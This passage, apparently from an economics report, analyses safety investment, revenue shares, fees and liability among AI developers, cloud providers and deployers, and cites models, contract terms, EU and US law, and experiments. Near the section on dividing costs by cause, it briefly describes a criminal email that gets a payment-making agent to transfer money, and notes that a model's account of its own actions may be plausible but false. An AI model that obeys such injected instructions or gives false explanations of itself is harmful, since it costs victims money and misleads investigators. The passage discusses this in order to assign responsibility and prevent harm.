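The rule in the last row of the table benefits everybody in the model. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. A single owner of both businesses would also choose a safety level of 1.

The companies could not reach this outcome just by promising to cooperate. Once the developer had invested 0.5, the deployer would gain by adding only 0.25, as in the earlier example of an even split. The developer would be left with 0.125, less than if it had never cooperated. The floors prevent the deployer from doing this. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

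Whether both companies benefit depends on the split, however. With the same two floors and an 80/20 split, the developer would have to invest about 0.55, above its own floor, because otherwise the deployer would lose money and withdraw. The developer's payoff would rise from 0.24 to 0.49, but the deployer's would fall from 0.09 to zero. Laufer and colleagues prove that a small enough increase in both companies' obligations helps both at any split, but their proof doesn't extend to large increases.

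The floors also require a regulator that can measure how safe the developer's model is before any deployer modifies it. If the regulator can only run a standard test, the developer will tailor the model to that test.

A further version, solved for nearly 50,000 combinations of floors and revenue shares, has the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Weak floors aimed mainly at the deployer again backfired, and floors of 0.5 and 1 again gave the highest joint payoff. When working on safety made performance more expensive, as it would if both needed the same engineers, the companies tended to specialise. If only the developer faced a strict floor, it worked on safety and left performance to the deployer, and they swapped roles if only the deployer faced a floor.

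### Tsoy's model of competing deployers

Tsoy models one developer that serves several competing deployers. The developer first chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each deployer over a fee. Each deployer then decides how much training to add, and finally the deployers compete for customers.

Deployers want safer models because accidents cost them money. The accident cost on each unit a deployer sells is b/N^β, where N is the effective amount of safety data behind its product, b measures how much accidents cost, and β measures how quickly that cost falls as N grows. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the cost. Machine learning researchers have found this pattern for many kinds of error, which keep falling as training data grows, but more and more slowly.

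The effective amount of data is N = k + n^ρ, where k is the deployer's own data, n is the developer's, and ρ is between 0 and 1. The developer's data counts for less because it is less relevant to the particular product. If ρ is one half, 10,000 of the developer's examples count as much as 100 of the deployer's.

Each deployer has a target for N and adds whatever is missing. If its target is 500 and the developer's 10,000 examples count as 100, it collects 400 of its own. If the developer collects 40,000 examples, which count as 200, the deployer collects only 300. Total safety stays at 500 until the developer passes 250,000 examples, after which the deployer adds nothing.

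So below that point, more work by the developer saves deployers money but does not make their products safer. The squared-cost version of the fine-tuning game has no floor, so the deployer adds the same amount whatever the developer has done. More work by the developer therefore makes the product safer in that version, without saving the deployer money.

### Why deployers may invest more than the industry would like

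A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can charge less and take customers from its rivals. Part of its gain from safety is business that its rivals lose, and the industry as a whole gains nothing when customers switch. Competing deployers therefore aim for more safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

The size of the effect depends on the number of deployers and how similar their products are. Tsoy measures similarity from 0 (unrelated products) to 1 (interchangeable products). With five deployers, a similarity of 0.5 and β = 1, his formulas give a target about 53 percent above the level that maximises industry profit.

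Customers also gain when lower costs lead to lower prices. If their gain is counted, the same five deployers fall about 3 percent short of the best level instead of exceeding it. This calculation still leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers.

Competition also works against safety in the model. As more deployers enter the market, each has fewer sales to protect, so its target falls. The developer's reward rises, because its training then reduces costs for more companies.

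### Hold-up and the developer's shortfall

The developer gets paid for safety only through the fee, which it negotiates after it has spent the money. Suppose that extra safety training would cost the developer $6 million and save each of five deployers $2 million. The total savings would be $10 million, so the companies as a group would be better off with the training. But if each deployer has the same bargaining power as the developer, its fee rises by only half of what it saves. The developer would collect $5 million for training that cost $6 million, so it doesn't do the training.

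Economists call this kind of underinvestment hold-up. The usual solution is to agree on the payment in advance. If each deployer promised $1.5 million before training began, the developer would make $1.5 million and each deployer would save $500,000. The promise would have to depend on something a court can check, such as a score on a named test.

Having several deployers adds another obstacle, because each would prefer the others to pay. Tsoy describes the shortfall as a collective-action problem, in which the deployers would together be willing to pay for more training than they fund by negotiating separately. He suggests that a regulator could subsidise the developer's safety work and recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

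In Tsoy's formulas, with equal bargaining power, a flat fee and ρ equal to one half, the developer collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit. Deployers make up the whole shortfall as long as they are still adding data of their own. The products are then just as safe, but the industry loses money because deployers do work that the developer could have done more cheaply.

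Total safety depends on the developer's investment only when the developer invests so much that deployers add nothing. Even then, the developer may invest at least as much as is best for the industry as a whole. Competition makes each deployer willing to pay more for safety than the whole industry gains from it, and a developer with enough bargaining power collects part of this higher price.

The fine-tuning game has no hold-up problem because the companies fix the revenue share before anyone invests. Investment falls short only because they divide the revenue. Real partnerships fall between fixing the terms before investment and bargaining over them afterward. For example, Amazon and Anthropic renegotiated Amazon's payments after Anthropic had already built the models. Tsoy's bargaining model describes smaller deployers less well, since they mostly pay a published price and do not negotiate.

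### Flat fees and fees per token

In Tsoy's model, the developer invests more when the deployer pays a subscription that covers running costs plus a flat sum than when it pays a fee per token. This holds even though, under the subscription, the developer earns no extra profit when the deployer uses more tokens.

The reason is that a fee per token makes each additional sale more expensive for the deployer, which has to charge more or sell less and loses customers to rivals. With five deployers and a similarity of 0.5, a deployer loses about $1.17 for every dollar that a higher token fee brings the developer. A flat subscription costs the deployer exactly what the developer receives, which leaves more to bargain over. With equal bargaining power, the subscription gives the developer 50 cents of each dollar that its safety training is worth to a deployer, compared with about 43 cents under token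 fees.

If ρ is one half, this difference leads the developer to collect about 27 percent less safety data under token fees. The products become less safe only if deployers don't make up for the missing data.

A developer that receives a flat fee and no share of revenue from additional usage can invest more in safety than one that profits from every token, but only if the parties agree on the fee after the safety work is done.

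### Why the two models disagree about weak rules

A weak minimum safety requirement for deployers cannot backfire in Tsoy's model. If each deployer's target is 500 and the law requires 490, nothing changes. If the law requires 600, deployers comply and the developer invests at least as much as before.

Tsoy attributes the contrast to the squared costs in Laufer and colleagues' game and to its lack of an explicit account of competition and bargaining. The squared costs matter a great deal. Without a floor, a developer in that game that stopped investing would reduce safety from 0.5 to 0.25 and lose half its revenue. The floor protects the developer from that loss by making the deployer make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's model, deployers make up the shortfall even without a law, so a weak floor gives the developer no new opportunity.

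In Tsoy's calculations, a deployer's safety investment does not depend on what its rivals invest, so this part of the argument does not require competition. A single deployer that could add data at a constant cost would also fill the gap.

When the developer does all the safety work, deployers have no gap to fill, and the lack of backfiring depends instead on bargaining over the fee. Leaving more work to a deployer reduces the deployer's gain from using the model, and therefore the fee the developer can negotiate. But under a revenue share fixed in advance, the developer receives the same percentage however much the deployer has to spend.

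Putting Tsoy's bargaining into Laufer and colleagues' game shows how much this matters. Costs are still squared, but the companies negotiate a flat fee after the developer has invested, with equal bargaining power. The developer then invests 0.25 and the deployer, which keeps all the revenue from its own work, adds 0.5. Safety is 0.75 and the developer earns 0.1875. A safety floor of 0.74 on the deployer has no effect, because the developer continues to invest 0.25. If it stopped investing, the deployer would have to spend about 0.55 to reach the floor, which would leave the companies only 0.19 to divide and the developer with less than 0.1.

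Backfiring thus depends partly on the form of payment. A developer paid a fixed percentage of sales can push safety costs onto its partner without losing income, whereas one that bargains over the partner's profit bears some of those costs itself. A contract that splits profit after agreed safety costs are deducted might also make the developer share them. Published token prices are closer to the fixed percentage, because they don't fall when one small deployer's compliance costs rise.

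The models agree more about rules for developers. In Tsoy's model, deployers respond to a floor on the developer by collecting less data, but total safety never falls. A moderate floor also raises industry profit while deployers are still adding data, because the developer would otherwise do too little of the work. A very strict floor could drive the developer out of the market. Laufer and colleagues find, in an example with three deployers, that a floor on the developer alone slightly improves the safety of all three products, while a floor on the deployers alone lowers the safety of two.

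### Adding a cloud provider

Neither safety model includes a company that hosts or resells the AI model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* includes hosting, but the developer provides it. Deployers pay the developer for each unit of data used in fine-tuning and for each request from their customers, so the developer earns all the revenue that in practice it might share with a cloud provider.

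The two safety models give different results if a cloud provider takes 20 percent and does no safety work. In the fine-tuning game, total safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, as in the x and y example. In Tsoy's model, if the provider takes 20 percent of the developer's flat fees and ρ is one half, the developer collects 36 percent less data. Deployers whose target exceeds what the developer supplies then add enough data to restore the total, so the provider's share makes safety more expensive without reducing it.

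The difference depends on whether deployers can replace the safety work a developer leaves out. They can guard against unqualified advice in a travel chatbot, which is Tsoy's example, but they can't make up for a skipped test for a dangerous ability that no deployer knows about. A cloud provider's cut of revenue should therefore do more harm to safety work that deployers can't replace.

Charges for fine-tuning can separately discourage deployers from investing in safety. If a deployer has to pay the developer or the cloud provider for each unit of safety data it uses, its own safety work becomes more expensive. In Tsoy's formulas with β equal to 1, a charge that raised the cost of each unit by 25 percent would lower a deployer's target by about 11 percent.

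### When partners cannot see the effort

In both safety models, the companies that move later know exactly how much safety work the developer has done. In the fine-tuning game without floors and with squared costs, hiding this would change nothing, because the deployer adds the same amount however much the developer has done. With a floor, hiding it would matter because the deployer would not know how much more it had to do to comply.

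Hidden effort would do more harm in Tsoy's model. If deployers cannot tell how much safety training an AI model has had, they will not pay a higher fee for more of it, and the developer has no reason to do more than the minimum. Deployers that expect this will do the safety training themselves if they can. The products might still reach the deployers' target, but without any extra safety that a more generous developer would have provided. System cards and outside tests reduce this problem because deployers can learn something about the AI model before they agree on a fee.

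In Tsoy's main model, deployers need no supervision because they bear the cost of their own accidents. In an extension where accidents also cost the developer money, the developer and deployer bargain over the deployer's safety investment as well as the fee. This assumes they can enforce the agreed investment, which is doubtful for much of a deployer's work.

A limited search found no 2026 model that combines safety investment with hidden effort or a separate cloud provider. Several recent papers study hidden effort in AI services but not safety investment. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a customer pays an agent to complete a task but cannot see which model the agent uses or how many tokens it spends. Among the contracts the paper considers, the best one for the customer makes payment a linear function of the result. The main analysis assumes that checking an answer costs nothing,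 and the paper's tests use benchmarks with known correct answers, including mathematics problems. Paying for safety this way is harder because there are no known answers to check against for accidents that have not happened.

*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) deals with services with no fixed end, such as monthly subscriptions. The customer again cannot see the provider's effort, and may stop at any time based on what it has seen of the service. The best contracts in this setting tie payment to a running statistical measure of the evidence about whether the provider did the promised work. A deployer could perhaps use such a contract for frequent errors like wrong refunds, but not for rare disasters.

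*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) studies a setting closer to a supply chain. One AI agent can pay to gather information that mainly helps the next agent in the team, and the others have only weak evidence of how hard it tried. This resembles a developer whose tests mostly benefit deployers. But the agents are language models, and their choices may be a poor guide to how companies behave.

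### Harms and choices outside the models

In Laufer and colleagues' game, safety is a single number, and every increase in it raises revenue. The game therefore can't represent a safeguard that protects third parties but drives customers away. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that accident costs fall predictably with more data. That assumption is plausible for bad advice but not for an attack that nobody has yet attempted.

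In an appendix, Tsoy extends the model to include harm to customers. Safer products have lower costs, so deployers sell more of them. If some accidents remain however much training a company does, higher sales can increase total harm. The best level of safety investment may then be lower than in the model without this harm. This result depends on harm growing in proportion to sales.

Tsoy also assumes that deployers are alike and that access to the model gives none of them enough of an advantage to drive out the others. In his analysis, competition pushes deployers above the industry's preferred level of safety. That competition would be weaker if one deployer took most of the market.

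Safety may also bring companies benefits that the contract does not cover. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), which adapts the fine-tuning game to rules on open models, adds a payoff for benefits, such as reputation, that the companies do not share through revenue. A similar term in the safety game would give a developer some reason to invest even if it kept none of the revenue.

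Neither safety model includes calendar time, so neither can represent a decision to delay releasing a finished AI model for two more months of testing, or how the revenue share affects that decision.

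## Who bears the loss when harm occurs

In both supply-chain models, companies benefit from safety work because accidents cost them money. Many serious accidents would cost other people far more, and a revenue-sharing contract gives the companies no reason to consider those losses. Liability law can give them a reason by making a company pay for the harm. Its effect on safety depends on which company ultimately pays and whether that company can afford to.

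### An accident in numbers

Suppose criminals use a model to empty strangers' bank accounts. The strangers lose $90 million, and the scandal costs the developer and the cloud provider a combined $10 million in sales. If the developer keeps 80 percent of revenue and the cloud provider 20 percent, the developer loses $8 million and the provider $2 million. Neither bears any of the $90 million, because the percentages apply only to what customers pay.

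Suppose the developer could run a $3 million test that lowers the chance of this accident by 10 percentage points. Counting everyone's losses, the test would save $10 million on average. It would save the developer only $800,000, so the developer wouldn't run it. A single firm that kept all the revenue would save $1 million and wouldn't run it either. Of the $9.2 million in benefits that the developer ignores, $200,000 is due to the revenue share and $9 million to the lack of liability.

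The table shows what each company would count as its own loss under different rules, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Developer | Cloud provider | Harm that neither counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 8 | 2 | 90 |
| Both pay damages, divided 80/20 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Developer pays all damages | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| Cloud provider pays all damages | 8 | 92 | 0 |
| Developer pays, but victims recover only a third | 38 | 2 | 60 |
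| Developer pays all damages, provider pays an equal fine | 98 | 92 | 0 |

The developer would run the test under every rule that makes it pay damages, even if victims recovered only a third of their losses. But when the developer pays all the damages, the cloud provider has no more reason to be careful than before. It would not spend $300,000 on customer screening that lowered the chance of the accident by 10 percentage points, because the screening would save it only $200,000.

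In the last row, each company takes nearly the whole loss into account. The companies could not arrange this between themselves, because Holmström's theorem applies when partners divide exactly what they earn or lose. A government can act as the outsider Holmström describes by taking money out of the partnership. But the companies then pay $180 million for $90 million of harm, which could drive a useful product off the market.

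### What the contracts cover

AI companies promise to pay some of their customers' legal bills, mainly for claims about intellectual property. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* indemnify paying customers against claims that Claude or its output violates intellectual property rights. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) indemnify API and enterprise customers against similar claims about the output they use. Neither document includes a similar promise for a deployer whose product helps a fraudster or injures a patient.

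The indemnities come with conditions. A customer loses OpenAI's protection if it "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant filters or safety features, and OpenAI does not indemnify customers for beta features. Anthropic does not pay to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's own data, from its changes to the service or output, or from combining Claude with other technology. Almost every deployer combines Claude with other technology, so a dispute could depend on whether the combination caused the problem.

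OpenAI's condition about filters rewards a deployer for keeping a safeguard on. A deployer that switched off a filter to make its product faster would have to pay for its own copyright lawsuits. However, a deployer gets no such reward for keeping on a filter that prevents only other kinds of harm.

Cloud providers make similar promises. In 2023, Microsoft extended its copyright commitment to OpenAI models on Azure for customers who used the safeguards it required, and Google promised to cover claims about its own models' training data and output. AWS defends customers against intellectual property claims over the output of listed services, according to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. In August 2026, Amazon's own Nova models were first on the list. AWS excludes claims that arise from infringing material the customer supplied.

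An older NZ Herald article reported that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's indemnities did not cover third-party models such as Anthropic's, even when customers used them on these companies' platforms. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in the article, called the indemnities "very narrowly focused and defined". AWS still attaches extra terms to third-party models, and its *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* classes Alibaba's Qwen models as third-party content.

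Customers who bought Claude through a cloud provider have dealt with both the provider and Anthropic. On Google's Vertex AI in 2024, the customer's contract for Claude was with Anthropic. In an older version of the terms for AWS's Bedrock, the customer agreed that Anthropic was not responsible for Bedrock or any other AWS service. Under such terms, a customer harmed by an attack that AWS's reviewers missed could not hold Anthropic responsible for the reviewers' mistake.

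For most other disputes between Anthropic and a customer, the commercial terms cap damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data. If a deployer pays Anthropic $500,000 a year and a court orders it to pay third parties $90 million, the deployer can recover at most $500,000 from Anthropic. It may well recover nothing, since Anthropic supplies output "as is" and makes the customer responsible for deciding whether a person should review that output.

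The cap also protects the deployer. If a deployer's carelessness caused a scandal that cost Anthropic $8 million in sales, Anthropic could not recover that money under these terms. Each company therefore gives up one way to punish the other for careless work.

Indemnities are exempt from the cap, and the deployer's is broader than Anthropic's. The deployer must cover third-party claims against Anthropic that relate to the deployer's inputs or to uses that break Anthropic's usage policy, while Anthropic's indemnity covers only intellectual property. If fraud victims sued Anthropic over a deployer's forbidden use of Claude, the deployer could owe the full $90 million, except to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's misconduct or breach of contract.

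OpenAI's service terms make users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and for supervising them in proportion to the possible consequences. This gives users a reason to supervise agents but does not make OpenAI pay for flaws that users could not have noticed. OpenAI sets its liability limits in a separate agreement.

### European and American law

These caps and exclusions bind only the companies that agree to them, so a third party harmed by an AI product can still sue any company that the law makes liable.

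The EU's AI Act gives different duties to different companies in the chain. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. For high-risk uses such as hiring, the maker of the finished system must manage its risks, while the organisation using it must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it and keep logs. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially changes it takes over the maker's duties. The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect.

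A company that breaks these rules can be fined. For developers of general-purpose models, the maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $40 billion of annual revenue could be fined up to $1.2 billion, far more than the harm in the example. Each company is responsible for its own duties, so sharing revenue with a partner does not weaken the threat of a fine. But a regulator can punish only the failures it can prove, so fines work best for the tasks that contracts can already enforce.

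Fines do not go to victims, but some victims can claim compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. If a defective component makes the finished product defective, the component's manufacturer can also be liable. A model built into a deployer's product could be such a component. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as its manufacturer.

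When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. If a defective model in a deployer's product caused €90 million of injuries and the deployer had only €5 million, the victims could collect the other €85 million from the model's developer. The developer could then try to recover a share from the deployer under national law. Contracts cannot reduce what the companies owe the victims, but they can affect how the companies divide the cost. For example, a manufacturer that uses a small software company's component can agree to waive its right to recover money from that company.

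The directive also protects a component maker from liability if the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. A developer could use this defence by arguing, for instance, that its model was safe until the deployer let it approve prescriptions without a doctor.

Many harms caused by AI fall outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss of data that they did not use professionally. People whose bank accounts were emptied would have to rely on other laws, which usually require proof that a company was at fault. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make such claims against AI companies easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

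Since January 2026, California law has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The law does not specify how liability is divided between developer and deployer, and each can still argue that the other was at fault.

### Why the legal split might not matter

If companies can adjust their prices, moving liability from one to another may have no effect on safety. Suppose a deployer pays a developer $30 million a year and spends another $2 million a year reviewing the model's output. Accidents then cause an average of $5 million of harm a year, compared with $9 million without the review. If the deployer is liable for this harm, its total cost averages $37 million a year.

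If a new law makes the developer liable instead, the developer can raise its fee to $35 million and require the deployer to continue the review. The deployer still spends $37 million in total, and the developer still has $30 million after paying for the harm. The companies keep the review because it saves them more than it costs, whoever pays the victims.

In an extension of his model of competing deployers, Tsoy finds that if a regulator moves part of the existing liability from deployers to the developer, fees rise, but safety investment and every company's profit stay the same.

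New liability encourages safety work by making accidents more expensive for the companies, but it also discourages that work by making the product less profitable, which leaves them with fewer sales to protect. Which effect is larger depends on how much the cost of accidents that training cannot prevent reduces the product's profit.

For example, suppose the highest price any customer would pay is $1, and 60 cents of that would remain after all costs except those of avoidable accidents. Avoidable accidents cost 1 cent per sale before any extra safety training. In Tsoy's formulas with β equal to 1, adding half a cent of liability for avoidable accidents and 3 cents for unavoidable ones raises the deployers' safety target by about 19 percent. If the liability for unavoidable accidents is 30 cents instead, the target falls by about 13 percent.

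If a court held companies responsible for harm they could not have prevented, the companies might do less safety work. But their product would also be smaller and cause fewer accidents, so total harm could still fall.

### When prices cannot do the job

Tsoy's result depends on the developer and the deployer agreeing on the deployer's safety work as well as the fee. In the example, if the developer can't enforce the $2 million review, the deployer saves that money by skipping it, and expected harm rises from $5 million to $9 million. A developer that foresees this charges $39 million instead of $35 million, so the deployer ends up $2 million worse off than if it could have made a binding promise to do the review.

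The legal split of liability now affects safety. The review costs the deployer $2 million and reduces expected harm by $4 million, so the deployer will do it voluntarily only if it bears more than half of the harm. Liability improves safety most when it falls on the company whose work is hardest for the others to enforce. If both companies do important work that is hard to enforce, dividing the liability weakens the incentive for each, just as dividing the revenue does.

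*Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) studies a similar problem between a medical platform and its physicians. Physicians can confirm an AI diagnosis, with a 10 percent chance of error, or take twice as long to make their own, with a 5 percent chance. Each error causes a loss of 2,000 in the paper's units, so the slower method reduces the expected loss by 100. The extra effort costs a physician 60, so physicians choose the slower method only if they bear more than 60 percent of the loss from errors.

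The platform in Xiao's example makes the physicians bear 40 percent of the liability. Shifting more to them becomes increasingly expensive for the platform, and the slower method would require at least nine physicians instead of five. Patients therefore get the method with twice as many errors. Xiao chose the numbers so that either method could end up being used, so they are not evidence about real clinics. The example shows how the liability split can change care when physicians choose their own method and the platform does not pay them more for the slower one.

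A large deployer that knows it can recover no more than a year's fees from the developer can ask for a lower price in return, so a liability cap alone does not stop expected losses from affecting the developer's revenue. But small deployers usually pay the published price, and no deployer can negotiate a discount for skipped safety work it doesn't know about. Suppose a test costing $1 million would reduce one deployer's expected liability by $3 million. If the deployer can recover at most $500,000 from the developer and cannot tell whether the test took place, the developer has no contractual reason to run it.

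The cap weakens the developer's incentive less when one flaw affects many products than when the harm is concentrated in one deployer's product. If a thousand deployers each paid the developer $500,000 a year and all had valid claims, the developer could owe them $500 million.

### Companies that cannot pay

Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a party takes too little care when it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. A company with $5 million can lose at most $5 million, whether the harm is $6 million or $90 million.

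The amount of assets a company needs before liability makes it careful depends on the legal rule. Suppose care costs $3 million a year and halves the annual chance of a $90 million accident from 10 to 5 percent. Care is worthwhile for society because it prevents an average of $4.5 million of harm a year. Under strict liability, where a company pays for accidents even if it was careful, care reduces the chance of losing its assets by 5 percentage points. The company needs more than $60 million of assets for this to be worth $3 million. Under a negligence rule, where a careful company pays nothing, care removes the whole 10 percent chance, so the company needs only more than $30 million.

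A deployer with $40 million would therefore be careful under a negligence rule but not under strict liability. The negligence rule has this effect only if the court can tell whether the company was careful, and much of a deployer's safety work is hidden. The earlier figures also leave out lost sales, which would give even a poor company some reason to take care.

Poor companies have little reason to buy full insurance. With a 10 percent annual chance of the accident, insurance for the full $90 million would cost at least $9 million a year. A deployer with $5 million would pay this to avoid an expected loss of only $500,000. Compulsory insurance could help, particularly if the insurer inspected the deployer's work and charged careless companies more.

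Price adjustment also harms victims when the liable company cannot pay in full. If only a deployer with $5 million is liable, the companies together expect to pay $500,000 a year in damages. If a rich developer were liable, they would expect to pay $9 million. They can share the $8.5 million difference through their fees, so both benefit from leaving liability with the company that cannot pay in full. The EU rule that lets victims claim the full amount from any liable company weakens this incentive, but only for the harms the directive covers.

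The same rule gives developers a reason to supervise deployers. A deployer's promise to indemnify Anthropic is worthless if the deployer is bankrupt, so Anthropic would have to pay any damages a court ordered against it. Anthropic could protect itself by requiring risky deployers to buy insurance or by refusing to serve them.

No company in the chain may be rich enough to pay for the largest disasters. Anthropic's $146.6 billion of available funds, for example, would not cover $1 trillion of harm. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that companies can profit from deploying AI agents whose work nobody has properly checked, while the public bears the risk of widespread failure. They call for liability rules that make companies take extreme losses into account. Damages awarded after a disaster cannot do this when the harm exceeds what a company owns, so companies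 would have to pay in advance, through insurance or fines for unsafe conduct.

### Dividing the cost by cause

A contract can make the company that caused a failure pay for it, instead of setting each company's share of every loss in advance. *Quality Improvement Incentives and Product Recall Cost Sharing Contracts* (Chao, Iravani and Savaskan, 2009) examines such contracts between a manufacturer and a supplier. Neither company can observe the other's efforts to make its components more reliable, but they can investigate why a product failed. Under one contract they investigate only some failures, and under the other they investigate every failure and divide part of the cost according to the result. Both contracts can lead the companies to make the best possible effort, but the selective one is more profitable for the supply chain.

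Contracts that make the company at fault pay avoid the problem in Holmström's theorem because an investigation provides separate evidence about each company's work. Suppose an accident costs $100 million, including damages, and comes from either a flaw in the developer's model or a flaw in the deployer's product. Under an even split, each company saves $50 million by preventing an accident it would have caused. If investigators always identify the company at fault and it pays the whole loss, each company saves the full $100 million by preventing such an accident.

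Even an imperfect investigation can give a stronger incentive than the even split. If investigators blame the right company 80 percent of the time, each company saves $80 million by preventing its own accident. At 50 percent, they do no better than chance, and the saving falls back to $50 million. The contract is worthwhile only if the extra care is worth more than the investigations cost.

AI contracts already divide some copyright costs by cause. Anthropic's exclusion for claims that arise from a customer's modifications, for example, requires someone to determine whether they caused the claim. Identifying the cause could be much harder when an agent makes an unauthorised payment.

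*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why organisations may not understand the risks of the AI they use. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, suppliers may not realise they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several companies' technologies interact. An investigator could face the same obstacles after an accident. Asking the model why it acted does not solve this, because its explanation may be plausible but false. An agent's behaviour can also change as it gains experience, so a fresh copy may not repeat the mistake.

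Suppose a developer trains a model to follow instructions more readily, a cloud provider installs a compressed version that is worse at spotting fraud, and a deployer lets it read emails and make payments. A criminal then sends an email that gets the model to transfer money. Investigators can reverse the three changes one at a time and run the task again. If each reversal alone prevents the transfer, all three companies caused the loss. Each would have the right incentive only if it had to pay for the whole loss, but together they would then pay three times the loss, and an outsider would again have to take the surplus. If they split the loss equally, each would consider only a third of it when deciding how much to spend on safety.

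Some customers have zero-data-retention terms, which would prevent even this test. Investigators would then have to rely on whatever records the deployer kept. A contract could require the deployer to keep its own logs and to bear the loss if they were missing.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, which Microsoft helped to fund, proposes that regulators consider each company's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its ability to prevent harm. The regulated organisation that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible. A contract could apply the same idea by assigning each safeguard to one company and making that company pay if the safeguard was missing. OpenAI's condition about filters already works roughly like this for copyright claims. Investigators would only have to check whether the filter was on, which is much easier than tracing the cause of an accident.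 However, that check would not catch a badly set threshold.

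## Evidence from experiments and other industries

The arguments about contracts and liability rest on the assumption that people take less care when they keep less of the benefit. Researchers have tested versions of this assumption on students, farmers, doctors, restaurants and trucking firms. None of this research covers AI companies, and only the restaurant and trucking studies measured anything close to safety.

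### Students who share revenue

Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, turned Holmström's problem into a game and paid 408 undergraduates at New York University to play it. Most of them played in anonymous groups of six. In each round, every student chose a number e from 0 to 100 to represent effort, and lost e²/100 points for it. The computer added up the six numbers, added or subtracted a random amount of up to 40, and credited the group with 1.5 points per unit of the total. Students saw their group's total but never anyone else's number.

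Under revenue sharing, the six students split the points equally. One more unit of effort earned the group 1.5 points, but the student who supplied it received only a sixth of that, or 0.25 points. A student who cared only about their own pay would stop at 12.5 units, where the last unit of effort also cost 0.25 points. The group would earn the most if everyone chose 75 units.

In the 33 groups that began with revenue sharing, the students' average effort fell with practice from about 35 in the first round, almost three times the selfish level, to below 19 in the 25th. If the experiment had ended after a few rounds, revenue sharing would have looked much less harmful.

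Each group then played another 25 rounds under a different scheme. Groups that had just used revenue sharing put in less effort under the new scheme than groups that had started with that scheme. Nalbantian and Schotter think a shared history of slacking destroyed the trust that students needed to risk choosing a high number. But groups that had worked hard under another scheme began revenue sharing with no more effort than other groups. If companies behave like these students, partners who replace a bad revenue split with a better one may not see much improvement at first.

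### Targets, competition and checks

Another scheme set an all-or-nothing target, like the one an outsider could run in Holmström's theory. The students shared the revenue if their group's output reached 450 and received about one point each if it didn't. In theory, if everyone in a group chooses an effort of 75, no member has a reason to change. But because of the random amount, even such a group would miss the target about half the time, and each member would then have spent 56 points on effort and received about one. Groups that missed the target often enough stopped trying.

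Competition between groups produced more effort than any other group scheme, although the average stayed well below 75. Two groups of six played against each other, and the group with the lower output gave 360 points to the winner, so each student gained or lost 60. Results varied less between groups than under the all-or-nothing target. Nalbantian and Schotter found the same ranking when they lowered the target or removed the random amount.

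A cloud provider that sells models from two developers could in principle run a similar contest by paying a bonus to the developer whose model does better on a safety test. But Nalbantian and Schotter note that competition can discourage cooperation between groups that depend on each other. A developer in such a contest would have a reason not to warn its rival about a new kind of attack.

The last scheme paid students individually. Each student received 112.5 points for an effort of at least 75, but only 18.75 points if a random check by the computer found a lower effort. When the chance of a check was 70 percent, the median student chose an effort of 75. When it was 30 percent, the median effort was close to zero among students who had previously faced the higher chance, and at times somewhat higher among those who had not.

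The payments explain the sharp difference. A student who did nothing saved 56.25 points of effort and risked losing 93.75 points of pay, so slacking was profitable whenever the chance of getting caught was below 60 percent. Cutting the checks by more than half therefore removed nearly all the effort. A tenfold larger penalty would have lowered the threshold to 6 percent, so rare checks can work if the penalty for failing one is large enough.

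Only 30 students took part in the monitoring sessions, and the stakes were low throughout, at about $15 for 80 minutes. The students had no way to agree on a plan or see who was slacking. Nalbantian and Schotter acknowledge that real colleagues talk to each other and may spot slackers better than their managers do. They cite many field studies in which companies became more productive after introducing group incentives such as profit sharing, but consider much of that research unreliable.

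### Farmers with a larger share of the crop

In *Moral Hazard*, Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of giving tenant farmers a larger share of their crop. BRAC, a development charity, rented plots of about half an acre in Uganda and offered them to young women in return for half the crop. After 304 women in 237 villages had signed up, the researchers randomly divided the villages into three groups. In the first, tenants learned that they could keep 75 percent of the crop. In the second, they kept half but would also receive cash at harvest, either as a fixed sum or partly through a lottery. In the third, they kept half with no extra payment.

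In ordinary comparisons, better farmers may negotiate larger shares, which makes the share look more effective than it is. This experiment avoids that problem because everyone had signed the same contract before the lots were drawn. A larger share also makes a farmer richer, which could itself change her behaviour, so the experiment used the two cash groups to measure that effect separately.

| What the tenant received | Average value of the crop | Spread of results, relative to the average |
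|---|---|---|
| 50% of the crop | $95 | 1.37 |
| 75% of the crop | $151 | 1.57 |
| 50% of the crop and a fixed sum | $113 | 1.66 |
| 50% of the crop and a partly random sum | $88 | 1.28 |

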